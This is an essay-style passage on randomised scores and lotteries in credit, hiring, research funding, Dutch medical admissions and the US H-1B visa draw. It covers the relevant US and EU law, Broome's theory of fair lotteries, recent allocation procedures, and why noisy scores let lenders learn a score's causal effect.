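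Houston's scores were not deliberately random, so the ruling does not reject the use of chance. The same reasoning would rule out a secret random draw, but if the district published its formula and recorded the random amount, a teacher could check her score and confirm that the district had followed its procedure. She might still object to losing her job over a random number.

Auditing a random draw takes different evidence from auditing a score. The United States holds a yearly lottery for immigrant visas, and the law requires a random order. In 2011 a programming error picked about 90% of the winners from people who had applied in the first two days of a month-long window. The State Department cancelled the results, although some 22,000 people had already learned that they had won, and a federal judge upheld its decision. The error was visible only in the pattern across all the winners.

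An institution could also cheat by repeating the draw until a favoured candidate won, and the stored number would look genuine. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic remedy. Before the draw, the institution publishes a scrambled version of its random seed, which commits it to that seed without revealing it. An auditor can later check that the institution used that seed.

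### Validation

Banks must also show that their models work. In April 2026 the three main American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The guidance does not mention chance or require repeatable scores. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

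Deliberate noise need not interfere with any of this, because the bank can validate the score from before the noise was added, provided that it keeps both numbers. Larger noise weakens the final score more. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, noise with a standard deviation of 10 leaves a correlation of about 0.99 between the original and final scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 40, which the strict regulator imagined in the last section would have required, lowers it to about 0.89. The bank would have to explain to its risk committee why it was making its predictions less accurate.

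The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank supervisor, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, and the supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. A cautious bank may take silence as a reason to keep doing what examiners have seen before, but it would do so out of habit and not because the law requires it.

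Regulation B has a specific validation rule for scores that use age as a factor. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the lender must revalidate such a system often enough to keep it statistically sound, for instance by checking the delinquency rate in each range of scores. Adding a little random noise to the scores would blur the differences between those rates, but the check would still reveal a model that had stopped working.

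Randomised scores can meet the consistency requirement in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the European rule that sounds most opposed to them. The article covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide admissions to education. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. This means that their level of performance must be consistent. A system that judges 80% of applicants correctly every year meets that requirement, even if a random draw affects which applicants it judges correctly.

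Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This rule seems aimed at things that go wrong, whereas a documented random draw is part of the design, though an opponent might still call the noise an inconsistency. Article 15 therefore probably permits randomised scores. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and that figure would have to include any accuracy lost to the noise.

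Lenders and employers do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in credit scoring and hiring. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that added noise to an old model in 2028 might therefore bring the whole model under the Act.

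### Does regulation prevent random interest rates?

Some researchers want lenders to vary interest rates at random, because that would show how the rate itself affects repayment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that we cannot presently observe this, "given regulatory requirements for lending institutions". They do not cite a rule, and the main American rules don't ban varying rates at random.

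The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on listed grounds, such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Drawing a rate at random without regard to these grounds is not discrimination of that kind. The duty to give reasons is also lighter for rates than for refusals. Refusing the terms an applicant asked for counts as adverse action unless she accepts a counteroffer. A borrower who asks for 11% and accepts 14% therefore has no right to reasons under Regulation B, though one who turns down the 14% does. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices when a lender charges more because of information from outside sources; the random part of a rate is not based on such information.

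Other rules limit how a lender can randomise interest rates. Many American states cap rates, so the lender can vary them only below the cap. The lender could also face a charge of deception if it told a borrower that her rate reflected her credit risk when part of it was random.

Lenders have run such trials. In the 1990s an American credit card bank mailed pre-approved offers with randomly varied introductory rates to hundreds of thousands of people, and the economist Lawrence Ausubel studied the results. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in *Observing Unobservables* (2009) on a South African lender that had randomised the rates in letters to about 58,000 former clients. These lenders varied the offers and left risk scores unchanged, but the borrowers still got randomly assigned rates, which is the scenario that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe.

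Their statement fits random approvals better than random rates. Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Since 2014, American mortgage lenders have had to determine in good faith that the borrower can repay. A lender that randomly approved a few applicants who had failed such an assessment would break these rules, but it could still randomise among those who had passed.

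### Liability, and odds that depend on race or sex

A fixed score protects a lender against claims of discrimination. The CFPB observes that scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively, and that unequal treatment is more likely where staff use their own discretion. A plaintiff in a discrimination case often looks for a comparator, someone with a similar file who got a better result. A lender that randomises its scores routinely produces such pairs, and in some of them the refused applicant will be black and the approved one white. The lender has a lawful answer only if it can prove that the draw was random.

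Randomisation will also make approval rates differ between groups by chance. Suppose that each month 200 black and 200 white applicants fall in a score band where everyone has a 50% chance of approval. The difference between the two groups' rates then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gap of 10 points or more will appear in about one month in 22, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 43%. A reporter or lawyer who saw only the figures for such a month would have reason to be suspicious.

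The risk from such gaps is smaller in credit than it was. Under the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act creates no liability for neutral policies that merely have a disproportionate effect on a group. The rule took effect in July 2026, but it remains unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Claims based on disproportionate effect remain possible under housing and employment statutes.

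Random decisions raise a much more serious legal problem when their probabilities depend on race or sex, because the rules against treating people differently by group then apply directly. Equalised odds, the standard that uses random decisions between two thresholds, usually needs different thresholds and probabilities for each group, as it did in the American credit data from the last section.

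In credit, age is the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use as a variable, so a lender cannot set the odds by race or sex. Outside mortgage lending, it usually may not ask for an applicant's race. Special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, used to be an exception. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them.

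Employment law is just as strict. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the practice of ranking candidates only against others of their own race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a promotion test for firefighters because too few black candidates had done well enough. An employer that held a draw with better odds for one group would have a weaker defence than New Haven, which had treated all the candidates' results alike by throwing them out. A draw with the same odds for everyone avoids this legal obstacle, but in general it cannot equalise the groups' error rates.

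### A teacher's score and two judges' coins

New York State rated teachers partly by a growth score, which compared their pupils' progress on tests with that of similar pupils elsewhere. Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, got 14 points out of 20 in one year and 1 out of 20 in the next, although her pupils' results were similar. She sued, and in *Lederman v. King* (2016) Justice Roger McDonough held that the second score was arbitrary and capricious.

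One of his reasons was convincing evidence that such models were biased against teachers whose pupils did very well or very badly. Another was that her class was small, and many of her pupils already scored so high that they had little room to show growth. The state also fitted teachers to a bell curve, so a fixed share had to be rated ineffective whatever their pupils achieved. Finally, nobody had explained the fall in her score from 14 to 1.

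Opponents of randomised scores can use this case, since noise would cause more swings of this kind. But Lederman's score was deterministic, and the court rejected it even though the same test results would have given her 1 point every time. The problem was that the state could not explain the swing. A school that added noise on purpose could at least explain it, but would then have to persuade a judge that rating teachers partly by luck served some purpose, and it is hard to think of one.

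When judges themselves have used chance, the reaction has been harsher. In 1982 Alan Friess, a New York City judge, tossed a coin to decide whether a pickpocket would serve 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state's judicial conduct commission determined that he should be removed. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed James Shull, who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child for part of the Christmas holiday. Shull was also removed for other serious misconduct, but the court treated the coin toss as grave because it suggested to the public that courts decide cases by chance rather than on the evidence.

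Friess could lawfully have imposed either sentence, and few would have questioned him if he had simply announced 20 days. The coin gave the defendant the shorter term, so he was no worse off. But Friess had failed to exercise judgement, which is what the parties go to court for. This reasoning applies most strongly to a public body that has promised an individual decision on the merits. It has less force against a bank, which can lawfully set a cut-off score of 650 without considering anyone's circumstances.

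### Chance that the law accepts

A 1968 US statute gives people facing a federal jury the right to one selected at random from a fair cross-section of the community. Once chosen, jurors must reason about the merits and may not decide by chance. In California, for example, a judge can set aside a verdict that jurors reached by drawing lots. Courts treat judges similarly, assigning cases to them at random but removing judges who toss coins to decide them.

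Random tax audits work in a similar way. The Internal Revenue Service examines some returns at random and uses the findings to improve the formula that selects suspicious returns for other audits. Its study of the 2001 tax year covered roughly 45,000 returns. Being audited is a burden, but the tax owed still depends on the return, so two people with identical finances owe the same amount even if only one of them is audited. In a random loan refusal, the draw determines the result itself.

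Test-score banding comes closer to a randomised score. It treats scores that differ by less than the test's measurement error as ties. The employer calculates the width of a band from the test's reliability, which is the correlation between the scores the same people would get on two versions of it. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of one score is 10 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two people's scores is √2 times as large, about 4.5. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives a band of about 8.8 points, so if the top score is 100, everybody who scored 92 or more counts as tied.

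The psychologist Frank Schmidt objected in 1991 that this logic undermines itself. A candidate with 91 is outside the band, although the test cannot reliably distinguish her from someone with 92, who is inside it. The higher scorer is also more likely to be the better candidate, even when the difference is small. American courts have nevertheless accepted banding. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), Judge Richard Posner compared it to letter grades in school and called it a normal way to remove meaningless gradations from scores, but added that adopting it to raise one race's scores would be unlawful.

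Banding leaves the employer to choose among people who are officially tied, and one way is to draw lots. Chicago did this with its 1995 entrance test for firefighters, which more than 26,000 people took. The city classed those who scored 89 or more out of 100 as well qualified and drew candidates at random from that group. People who scored 65 to 88 passed, but the city told them it was unlikely to call them. Black applicants sued in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* because the cut-off at 89 excluded them disproportionately, and in 2005 a federal judge found that the city had not justified it. The city lost because of the cut-off, not because it chose at random among the people above it.

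## The case that fairness sometimes requires a lottery

Chicago drew lots because it had rated far more people as well qualified than it could hire, and a lottery was a convenient way to choose among them. Some philosophers go further and argue that an institution in that position owes its candidates a lottery. If they are right, the institution has to justify using a fixed ranking, because picking only the top scorers would wrong lower-ranked candidates who also had a good claim to a job.

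### What a claim is

The British philosopher John Broome gave the most influential version of this argument in a 1990 article, *Fairness*. It rests on the idea of a claim, a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. There are often good reasons to give people things we don't owe them, and these are not claims. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, imagines needing an onion to cook dinner. He may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped in the past, but very few other people owe him an onion, however much he needs one.

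Needs, merit, promises and debts of gratitude can all create claims, and Broome doesn't give a full list. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson add that some claims appear only when there is something to hand out. The best candidate for a job has no claim on a company that isn't hiring, but she gains one when a post opens.

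Broome distinguishes claims from rights and from benefits. A right settles the matter by itself, so a hospital may not take a sleeping patient's liver, even if someone else would gain more from it. Benefits can be added up, and when the larger total wins, the loser has no remaining complaint. Stronger reasons can outweigh a claim without removing it, so a decision can be right overall and still be unfair to someone.

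His example is a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. Everyone in the squad has an equal claim to stay behind, but one soldier has talents that make success more likely. If the mission matters enough, perhaps the commander should send her. Sending her is still unfair, because her talents don't weaken her claim to stay alive.

Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. This is easy when the good can be divided. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) describes a man who owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40 left. Intuitively, he should pay them 10 and 30. Nobody can divide a kidney or a university place this way, so Broome would divide the chance of getting it instead. He calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, second best to receiving the good itself. If two patients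 have equal claims on one kidney, each should have a 50% chance.

### Why a lottery is only second best

After the draw, one patient has a kidney and the other does not, although their claims were equal. Piller points out that on Broome's theory the only perfectly fair course would be to give the kidney to nobody. A doctor should not do that, because the waste would be worse than the unfairness. A lottery is therefore right only when using the good matters more than perfect fairness. In that case, a lottery is fairer than giving the good to one claimant without a draw.

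Broome's theory therefore supports the opponents of randomised scores when a bank could lend to both applicants who score 640, because approving or refusing both would be fairer than drawing lots. His argument for a lottery applies only when the bank does not have enough money to lend to both.

Some philosophers do not accept that refusing both people can be perfectly fair. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, an article with the same title as Broome's, imagines owing Jack and Jill £50 each, having the money, and burning it. He would have treated them equally but wronged them both. In Wintein and Heilmann's theory, fairness likewise requires satisfying certain claims as far as possible before sharing in proportion. On this view, a hospital that owed the kidney to its patients would be unfair if it left the kidney unused, so the lottery looks less like a compromise.

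### Unequal claims and Hooker's objection

Claims are rarely exactly equal. When they differ, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, which Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, expresses as a formula:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims.

If Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, she has a 2/3 chance and he has 1/3.

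Broome's argument for weighting is that a tiny difference between claims should not have a huge effect. If two patients with equal claims must have equal chances, it is hard to believe that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 0.51 probability of surviving with it and the other with a 0.49 probability. A hospital that always chose the first would give the second no chance because of a gap that its prediction model probably can't measure reliably.

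Hooker accepts lotteries between equal claims but thinks weighted ones are unfair. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, which one person needs to save her life and another needs to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the finger about one chance in a thousand. Hooker asks how it could be right to take that risk. He also imagines two people, one four times as deserving as the other, and thinks it completely fair for the more deserving one to win every time. In his view, equal claims call for a draw because equal chances are the best substitute for equal shares, and this reason does not apply to unequal claims.

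Jain and colleagues restate the objection as a choice between two patients whose chances of survival are 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose that both will die without the kidney and that the hospital weights the lottery by their chances of surviving with it.

| Odds of survival with the kidney | Average survival if the stronger patient always gets it | Average survival with a weighted lottery | Loss, in percentage points |
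|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

The lottery loses about one life per hundred draws in both the first and last rows, so the number of lives lost can't explain why it seems reasonable in one case and outrageous in the other. The cases differ in what happens after an unlucky draw. Between the patients at 0.51 and 0.49, the weaker one wins about half the time, and each win lowers the chance of saving a life by only 2 percentage points. Between the patients at 0.99 and 0.01, the weaker one wins once in a hundred draws, and the hospital then gives the kidney to someone who will almost certainly die anyway. A weighted lottery loses the most lives between these extremes, where one patient has clearly better odds and the other still has a real chance.

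A follower of Broome can reply that fairness is only one consideration. The man with the injured finger has a claim, but the hospital should override it, just as the commander may send the talented soldier. This gives the right result in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Hooker's objection, because Hooker denies that the man was treated unfairly at all. The two sides disagree about whether overriding a much weaker claim is unfair to the person who has it, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

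In a 2015 article, James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raised a more practical problem, arguing that nobody can calculate how much more an arm counts than a finger. Sharadin replies that the formula needs only relative strengths, which we can sometimes judge, and that measuring claims is a separate task from saying how to treat them.

An institution that runs a weighted lottery still has to measure the strength of each person's claim. A score is not enough to set the weights, because they also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose two applicants score 700 and 650 and the lender has money for one loan. If the lender uses the raw scores as weights, the stronger applicant has a 52% chance of getting the loan. If it decides that a score of 600 gives no claim and counts only the points above it, the weights are 100 and 50, and her chance is 67%.

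### Three procedures for drawing lots

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory into procedures that an institution could run on a model's predictions. They want everyone with a claim to have some chance, and people with stronger claims to have a better one. A fixed ranking does neither, because everyone below the cut-off has no chance, however strong their claim. A lottery with equal odds gives everyone a chance but ignores the strength of their claims.

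The basic weighted lottery fills one place at a time. The institution adds up the claims of everyone still waiting, gives each person a chance equal to her share of the total, and draws a winner. It then removes the winner, recalculates the shares and draws again until no places are left.

Suppose four applicants with claims of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 compete for two places. The claims add up to 2, so the applicants' chances in the first draw are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the applicant with the strongest claim wins, the other three claims total 1.2, and those applicants' chances in the second draw are 50%, 33% and 17%. Working through every possible first winner gives each applicant's overall chance.

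| Claim | Fixed ranking | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The partial lottery, which research funders already use, addresses Hooker's objection by leaving people with the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw. In Jain and colleagues' version, the people closest to the cut-off get weighted rather than equal chances. In the table, the strongest applicant gets the first place, and the next two compete for the second with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each applicant's claim equals their probability of success, the average success rate is 70% with the fixed ranking, 66% with the partial lottery and 58% with the weighted lottery.

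The partial lottery treats the cases near the cut-off as the doubtful ones, but some people's predictions depend heavily on which data the developer happened to use for training. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose drawing lots where retrained models disagree. The institution trains the model several times, each time on a different random sample of the data, and ranks everyone with each version. People whom every version selects get a place. The remaining places are allocated by a lottery that weights each person by the proportion of versions that selected her. With eleven versions, someone selected by nine has three times the weight of someone selected by three, and someone selected by none has no chance.

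### The test on Swiss unemployment data

Jain and colleagues tested these procedures on Swiss records from 2003. They imagined a job centre that could offer places on support programmes to a quarter of the unemployed, and assumed that the people with the best claims were those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They used the records of 78,294 people who had received no such support, 44% of whom did stay unemployed that long. They judged each procedure by its precision, the percentage of places that went to people who were out of work for at least a year.

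They compared three kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors; a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions; and a random forest, which averages many trees. They trained each model eleven times, each time on half of the available training data.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places filled by lot | 14.0% | 32.2% | 73.7% |
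| People in the draw | 6.8% | 15.0% | 39.0% |
| Precision with a fixed ranking | 63.1% | 64.3% | 62.9% |
| Precision with lots where models disagree | 62.9% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Precision with lots near the cut-off | 62.8% | 63.7% | 58.9% |

With random forests, the job centre could fill nearly a third of its places by a lottery among 15% of the people and lose only 0.2 percentage points of precision. Of every 1,000 places, 641 would go to people who needed them, instead of 643. If every place were filled at random, about 440 would go to people who needed them, so the model is useful overall but makes little difference when choosing among the people in the lottery.

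The loss from drawing lots near the cut-off was much larger with decision trees, at 4 points, because these models are less stable and their versions gave conflicting results for far more people. Jain and colleagues also tried drawing lots among outliers, people unlike almost anyone in the training data. This affected only 1% to 3% of places but caused a loss of 0.4 to 0.7 points, more than drawing the same number of lots near the cut-off.

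The test counts long-term unemployment only as a yes or no, and it does not measure whether the support would have helped anyone find work. But it shows that the usual objection, that lotteries waste accuracy, can be very weak, provided the draw covers only people whom the model can't reliably tell apart. Jain and colleagues add that lotteries would reduce systemic exclusion, in which every institution rejects the same person.

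### Why they exclude criminal justice

Jain and colleagues would not randomise verdicts or other outcomes in criminal justice. Claims are comparative, because one person's chance of a kidney depends on who else needs it, but a defendant's case does not depend on anyone else's, since convicting one person never requires acquitting another. The court has to respect the defendant's rights and try to find out whether the accusation is true.

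By the same argument, Broome's theory gives no reason to add noise to a risk score when each person is assessed separately. It might give a reason to draw lots when 200 offenders need one of 50 places on a drug treatment programme.

### Uncertainty and newer designs

Jain and colleagues' second argument for lotteries is that fixed rankings treat uncertain predictions as certain. In a widely used American census dataset, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. Picking the top scorers will therefore produce many mistakes, and picking the same way every time will repeat them on the same kinds of people.

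Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a research funder knows how likely its reviewers are to be wrong, some fixed way of choosing will do at least as well on average as any lottery. A lottery is a mixture of fixed choices, so its average result can't be better than the best choice in the mixture. If one proposal has a 60% probability of being better than another, the funder does best by choosing it every time. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to draw lots. To justify a lottery, the funder also needs to believe that the losers have claims to the funding, or to doubt its own probabilities.

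Funders have good reason for this doubt. Reviewers use marking scales in different ways, statistical models of their errors have worked badly in practice, and there is usually no later measure of a proposal's true quality. Goldberg and colleagues therefore give each proposal a range of plausible scores, such as from its lowest mark to its highest. If two proposals' ranges overlap, the funder doesn't know which is better; otherwise, the one with the higher range is clearly better.

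Their method, called MERIT, sets each proposal's odds of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded in the worst case. Suppose two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant. A funder that picks one by a fixed rule may pick the wrong one, but a coin toss gives it a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever that is. MERIT applies the same idea to thousands of proposals.

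MERIT also ensures that a clearly better proposal never loses to a worse one. Many existing lotteries lack this guarantee. If a funder gives every proposal scoring above 6 an equal chance, a proposal with marks between 6 and 7 may win while one with marks between 8 and 9 loses. MERIT prevents this by moving probability from the worse proposal to the better one until the better one is certain to win or the worse one has no chance.

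In a simulation with papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, MERIT gave the papers in the lottery a 16% to 83% chance of selection, while the Swiss National Science Foundation's method gave them all a 20% chance. On the Swiss funder's own data, the two methods barely differed, and each used a lottery for fewer than 4% of proposals.

Under both methods, more money can lower a proposal's chances. Suppose two proposals have equal odds of winning a single grant because, given their ranges, either could be the best. If the funder can afford a second grant, one of the two may be certain to win, while the other has to compete with two weaker proposals whose ranges overlap its own. Its chance falls from one half to one third. In the Swiss funder's data from 2020, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52% when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90.

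Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found that when one reviewer changed one mark by one point, a conference paper's chance of selection could shift by more than 30 percentage points under both MERIT and the Swiss method. Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, is the weighted lottery described earlier, in which the chance rises in a straight line with the score. The funder multiplies each score by a fixed number, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1, and the funder chooses the amount so that the final chances add up to the number of grants. In the earlier example with four candidates, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the funder doubles each score and subtracts 0.6.

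The multiplier limits how much one reviewer can change a proposal's chance of a grant. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants, and five reviewers mark each proposal from 0 to 1. With a multiplier of 2.5, a reviewer who raises a mark by 0.1 raises the proposal's average by 0.02 and its chance by at most 5 percentage points. A bound proved by Goldberg and colleagues implies that the winners' average score is then at most 0.08 below that of the top 20. With an equal draw among all 100 proposals, the gap could reach 0.8.

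A funder can't always guarantee both that a clearly better proposal never loses and that a tiny change in the reviews has only a small effect on a proposal's chances. If the ranges are narrow and none of them overlap, the first guarantee means the top 20 must win. A tiny change that swaps the proposals ranked 20th and 21st then moves one from certain success to certain failure. Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT for funders that don't trust the numbers on the marking scale, and the linear lottery for those that mainly want to limit the effect of any single review.

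### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have adopted lotteries more readily than most institutions. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using them in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019 and draws its winners in public, from a glass jar. Goldberg and colleagues also list the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation, Science Foundation Ireland and funders in Austria and Sweden.

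Funders usually give practical reasons for randomising and say little about applicants' claims. The British government's Metascience Unit, which studies how research is funded, reported in 2025 that randomisation saves panels time, because members who disagree about proposals near the funding line can leave the choice to chance. Some funders also hope to fund riskier ideas and reduce favouritism.

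Surveys have found that most scientists with doctorates support lotteries in grant funding, whereas members of the American public disliked deciding at random when two models disagreed. Scientists may be more tolerant because they have sat on panels and seen how little good proposals differ. They also risk losing only a grant, not their health or liberty, and they can usually apply again.

The British Academy extended its trial in 2025 after both applicants and winners became more diverse. That year, Finn Luebber and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that a German programme that drew lots before peer review had more women taking part and lower estimated costs. Both findings are encouraging, but other changes at the same time may have contributed to them.

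### The Dutch medical school lottery

Dutch medical schools used a weighted lottery for decades, and its history closely follows the philosophical argument. In the 1970s the Netherlands had more medical school applicants than places. Some parties wanted to select by school grades and others wanted everyone to have the same chance, so they compromised on a national lottery weighted by average marks in the school-leaving examinations. For many years, applicants with an average of at least 8.5 out of 10 had about twice the weight of those with an average of 7 to 7.5, and three times the weight of those who had barely passed.

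Economists later found that the lottery's winners earned at least 20% more than its losers for the next two decades. In 1996 Meike Vernooy lost the lottery despite having an average grade of 9.6. The public was outraged, and many people concluded, as Hooker would, that someone with so strong a claim should not have faced a lottery at all.

The government appointed a committee under the psychologist Pieter Drenth and then changed the law. From about 2000, applicants with an average of 8 or more got a place automatically, and medical schools could choose some of the other students themselves, so the weighted lottery became a partial one. The schools gradually selected more students by tests, interviews and motivation, and the government abolished the lottery for students entering from 2017.

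Critics then objected that selection was expensive, predicted later performance only modestly, and favoured applicants whose parents were doctors or could pay for coaching. The Dutch public had rejected a lottery that could turn away an outstanding student, but the country never found a way of selecting among the other applicants that everyone accepted. Since the 2023–24 academic year, the law has again allowed universities to use lotteries for oversubscribed courses, alone or combined with selection.

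### The American visa lottery

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs, and most employers compete for 85,000 new visas a year. Employers register the people they want to hire, and the government holds a lottery when there are too many. For years each registration had equal odds, so a person with several job offers had several entries. In the 2023 draw, more than half of the 759,000 eligible registrations were for people who had more than one. The government then gave each person a single entry, and eligible registrations fell to about 470,000 the following year.

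The Department of Homeland Security has twice tried to favour better-paid workers. It sorts jobs into four wage levels by how their pay compares with that of other jobs in the same occupation and area. A rule issued in January 2021 would have filled the places from the highest level down, leaving almost none for the lowest. A federal court struck the rule down that September because the official who issued it had not lawfully held his post.

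In December 2025 the department adopted a weighted lottery instead. A worker at the lowest wage level gets one entry, and a worker at the highest gets four.

| Wage level | Entries | Estimated chance with equal odds | Estimated chance with the weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 30% | 15% |
| II | 2 | 30% | 31% |
| III | 3 | 30% | 46% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 30% | 61% |

The rule took effect on 27 February 2026, days before registration opened for the next year's visas. Unlike the 2021 rule, it meets both of Jain and colleagues' conditions, because a higher level gives a better chance and nobody's chance is zero.

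It is less clear that the weights measure claims. The department justified them by the economic value of highly skilled and highly paid workers. On Broome's theory, that value is a benefit and not something the government owes the applicant. Because the levels compare people only within an occupation and area, an experienced worker in a modestly paid field can have four entries while a new graduate with a higher salary in a better-paid field has one.

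## The case for randomising scores in order to learn

A bank with enough money to lend to both applicants at 640 doesn't have to choose between them, but it may still want to randomise to learn what effects its scores have. If a high risk score raises the interest rate and the borrower then defaults, the bank cannot tell whether the score predicted the default or helped to cause it. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Randomising some scores or decisions could answer both questions, but the bank would then be experimenting on its applicants.

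### Why a deterministic score hides its own effect

Suppose a lender charges 20% interest to every borrower with record A, which shows late payments, and 10% to every borrower with record B, which is clean. Later, 24% of the A borrowers and 12% of the B borrowers default. The interest rate may make no difference, and people with record A may be twice as likely to default. Or each percentage point of interest may add one point to the default rate, in which case the records account for only 2 points of the 12-point difference between the groups.

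| Record | Rate charged | Defaults observed | Defaults at the other rate, if the rate has no effect | Defaults at the other rate, if each point of interest adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 12% | 22% |

Both explanations fit the lender's data perfectly. Data on another million borrowers would not help distinguish them, because the lender never charges 10% to anyone with record A. If it charged 10% to a random tenth of the A borrowers, about 24% of them would default under one explanation and about 14% under the other.

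Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state the problem generally. Let X be a person's record, Ŷ the score and Y the outcome. The lender wants to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome among people with record x if the lender set their score to ŷ. The "do" means that the lender imposes the score, whatever the record would normally produce. Under a deterministic score f, people with record x only ever appear in the data with the score f(x). A second function, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), ignores the score it is given and still fits the data as well as the true M does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data collected under a deterministic score cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions.

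For example, suppose that Y = αx + βŷ, where α is the direct effect of the record x and β is the effect of the score ŷ. If the score is a fixed multiple of the record, ŷ = ξx, then Y = (α + βξ)x. The lender can estimate α + βξ precisely but cannot work out β from it.

This matters when the lender replaces its model. Suppose it forecasts outcomes from the record alone, using data collected under the old model, and each extra point of score changes the outcome by β. Replacing the model then adds β² times the average squared difference between the old and new scores to the average squared error of the forecasts. If β is 0.5 and the two scores typically differ by 20 points, the increase is 100, which is the average squared error of forecasts that each miss by 10 units of the outcome.

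Adding noise to the score gives people with the same record different scores for reasons unrelated to their prospects, so any systematic difference in their outcomes must come from the score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the lender can then recover M for every combination of record and score that the noise can produce. If the noise never exceeds 20 points, the lender can forecast the effect of a new model that moves someone's score by 15 points, but not one that moves it by 50. Normally distributed noise has no such limit in theory, but in practice, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it raises a score by 50 points or more for only about one in 3.5 million applicants.

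They tested this on American census records, adding an invented effect of the prediction on income. They trained a second model on data collected under one scoring model and checked its forecasts under another. When the original scores were deterministic, including them as an input made the second model's forecasts worse. When the scores contained noise, the second model learned their effect and its forecasts stayed accurate under the new scoring model.

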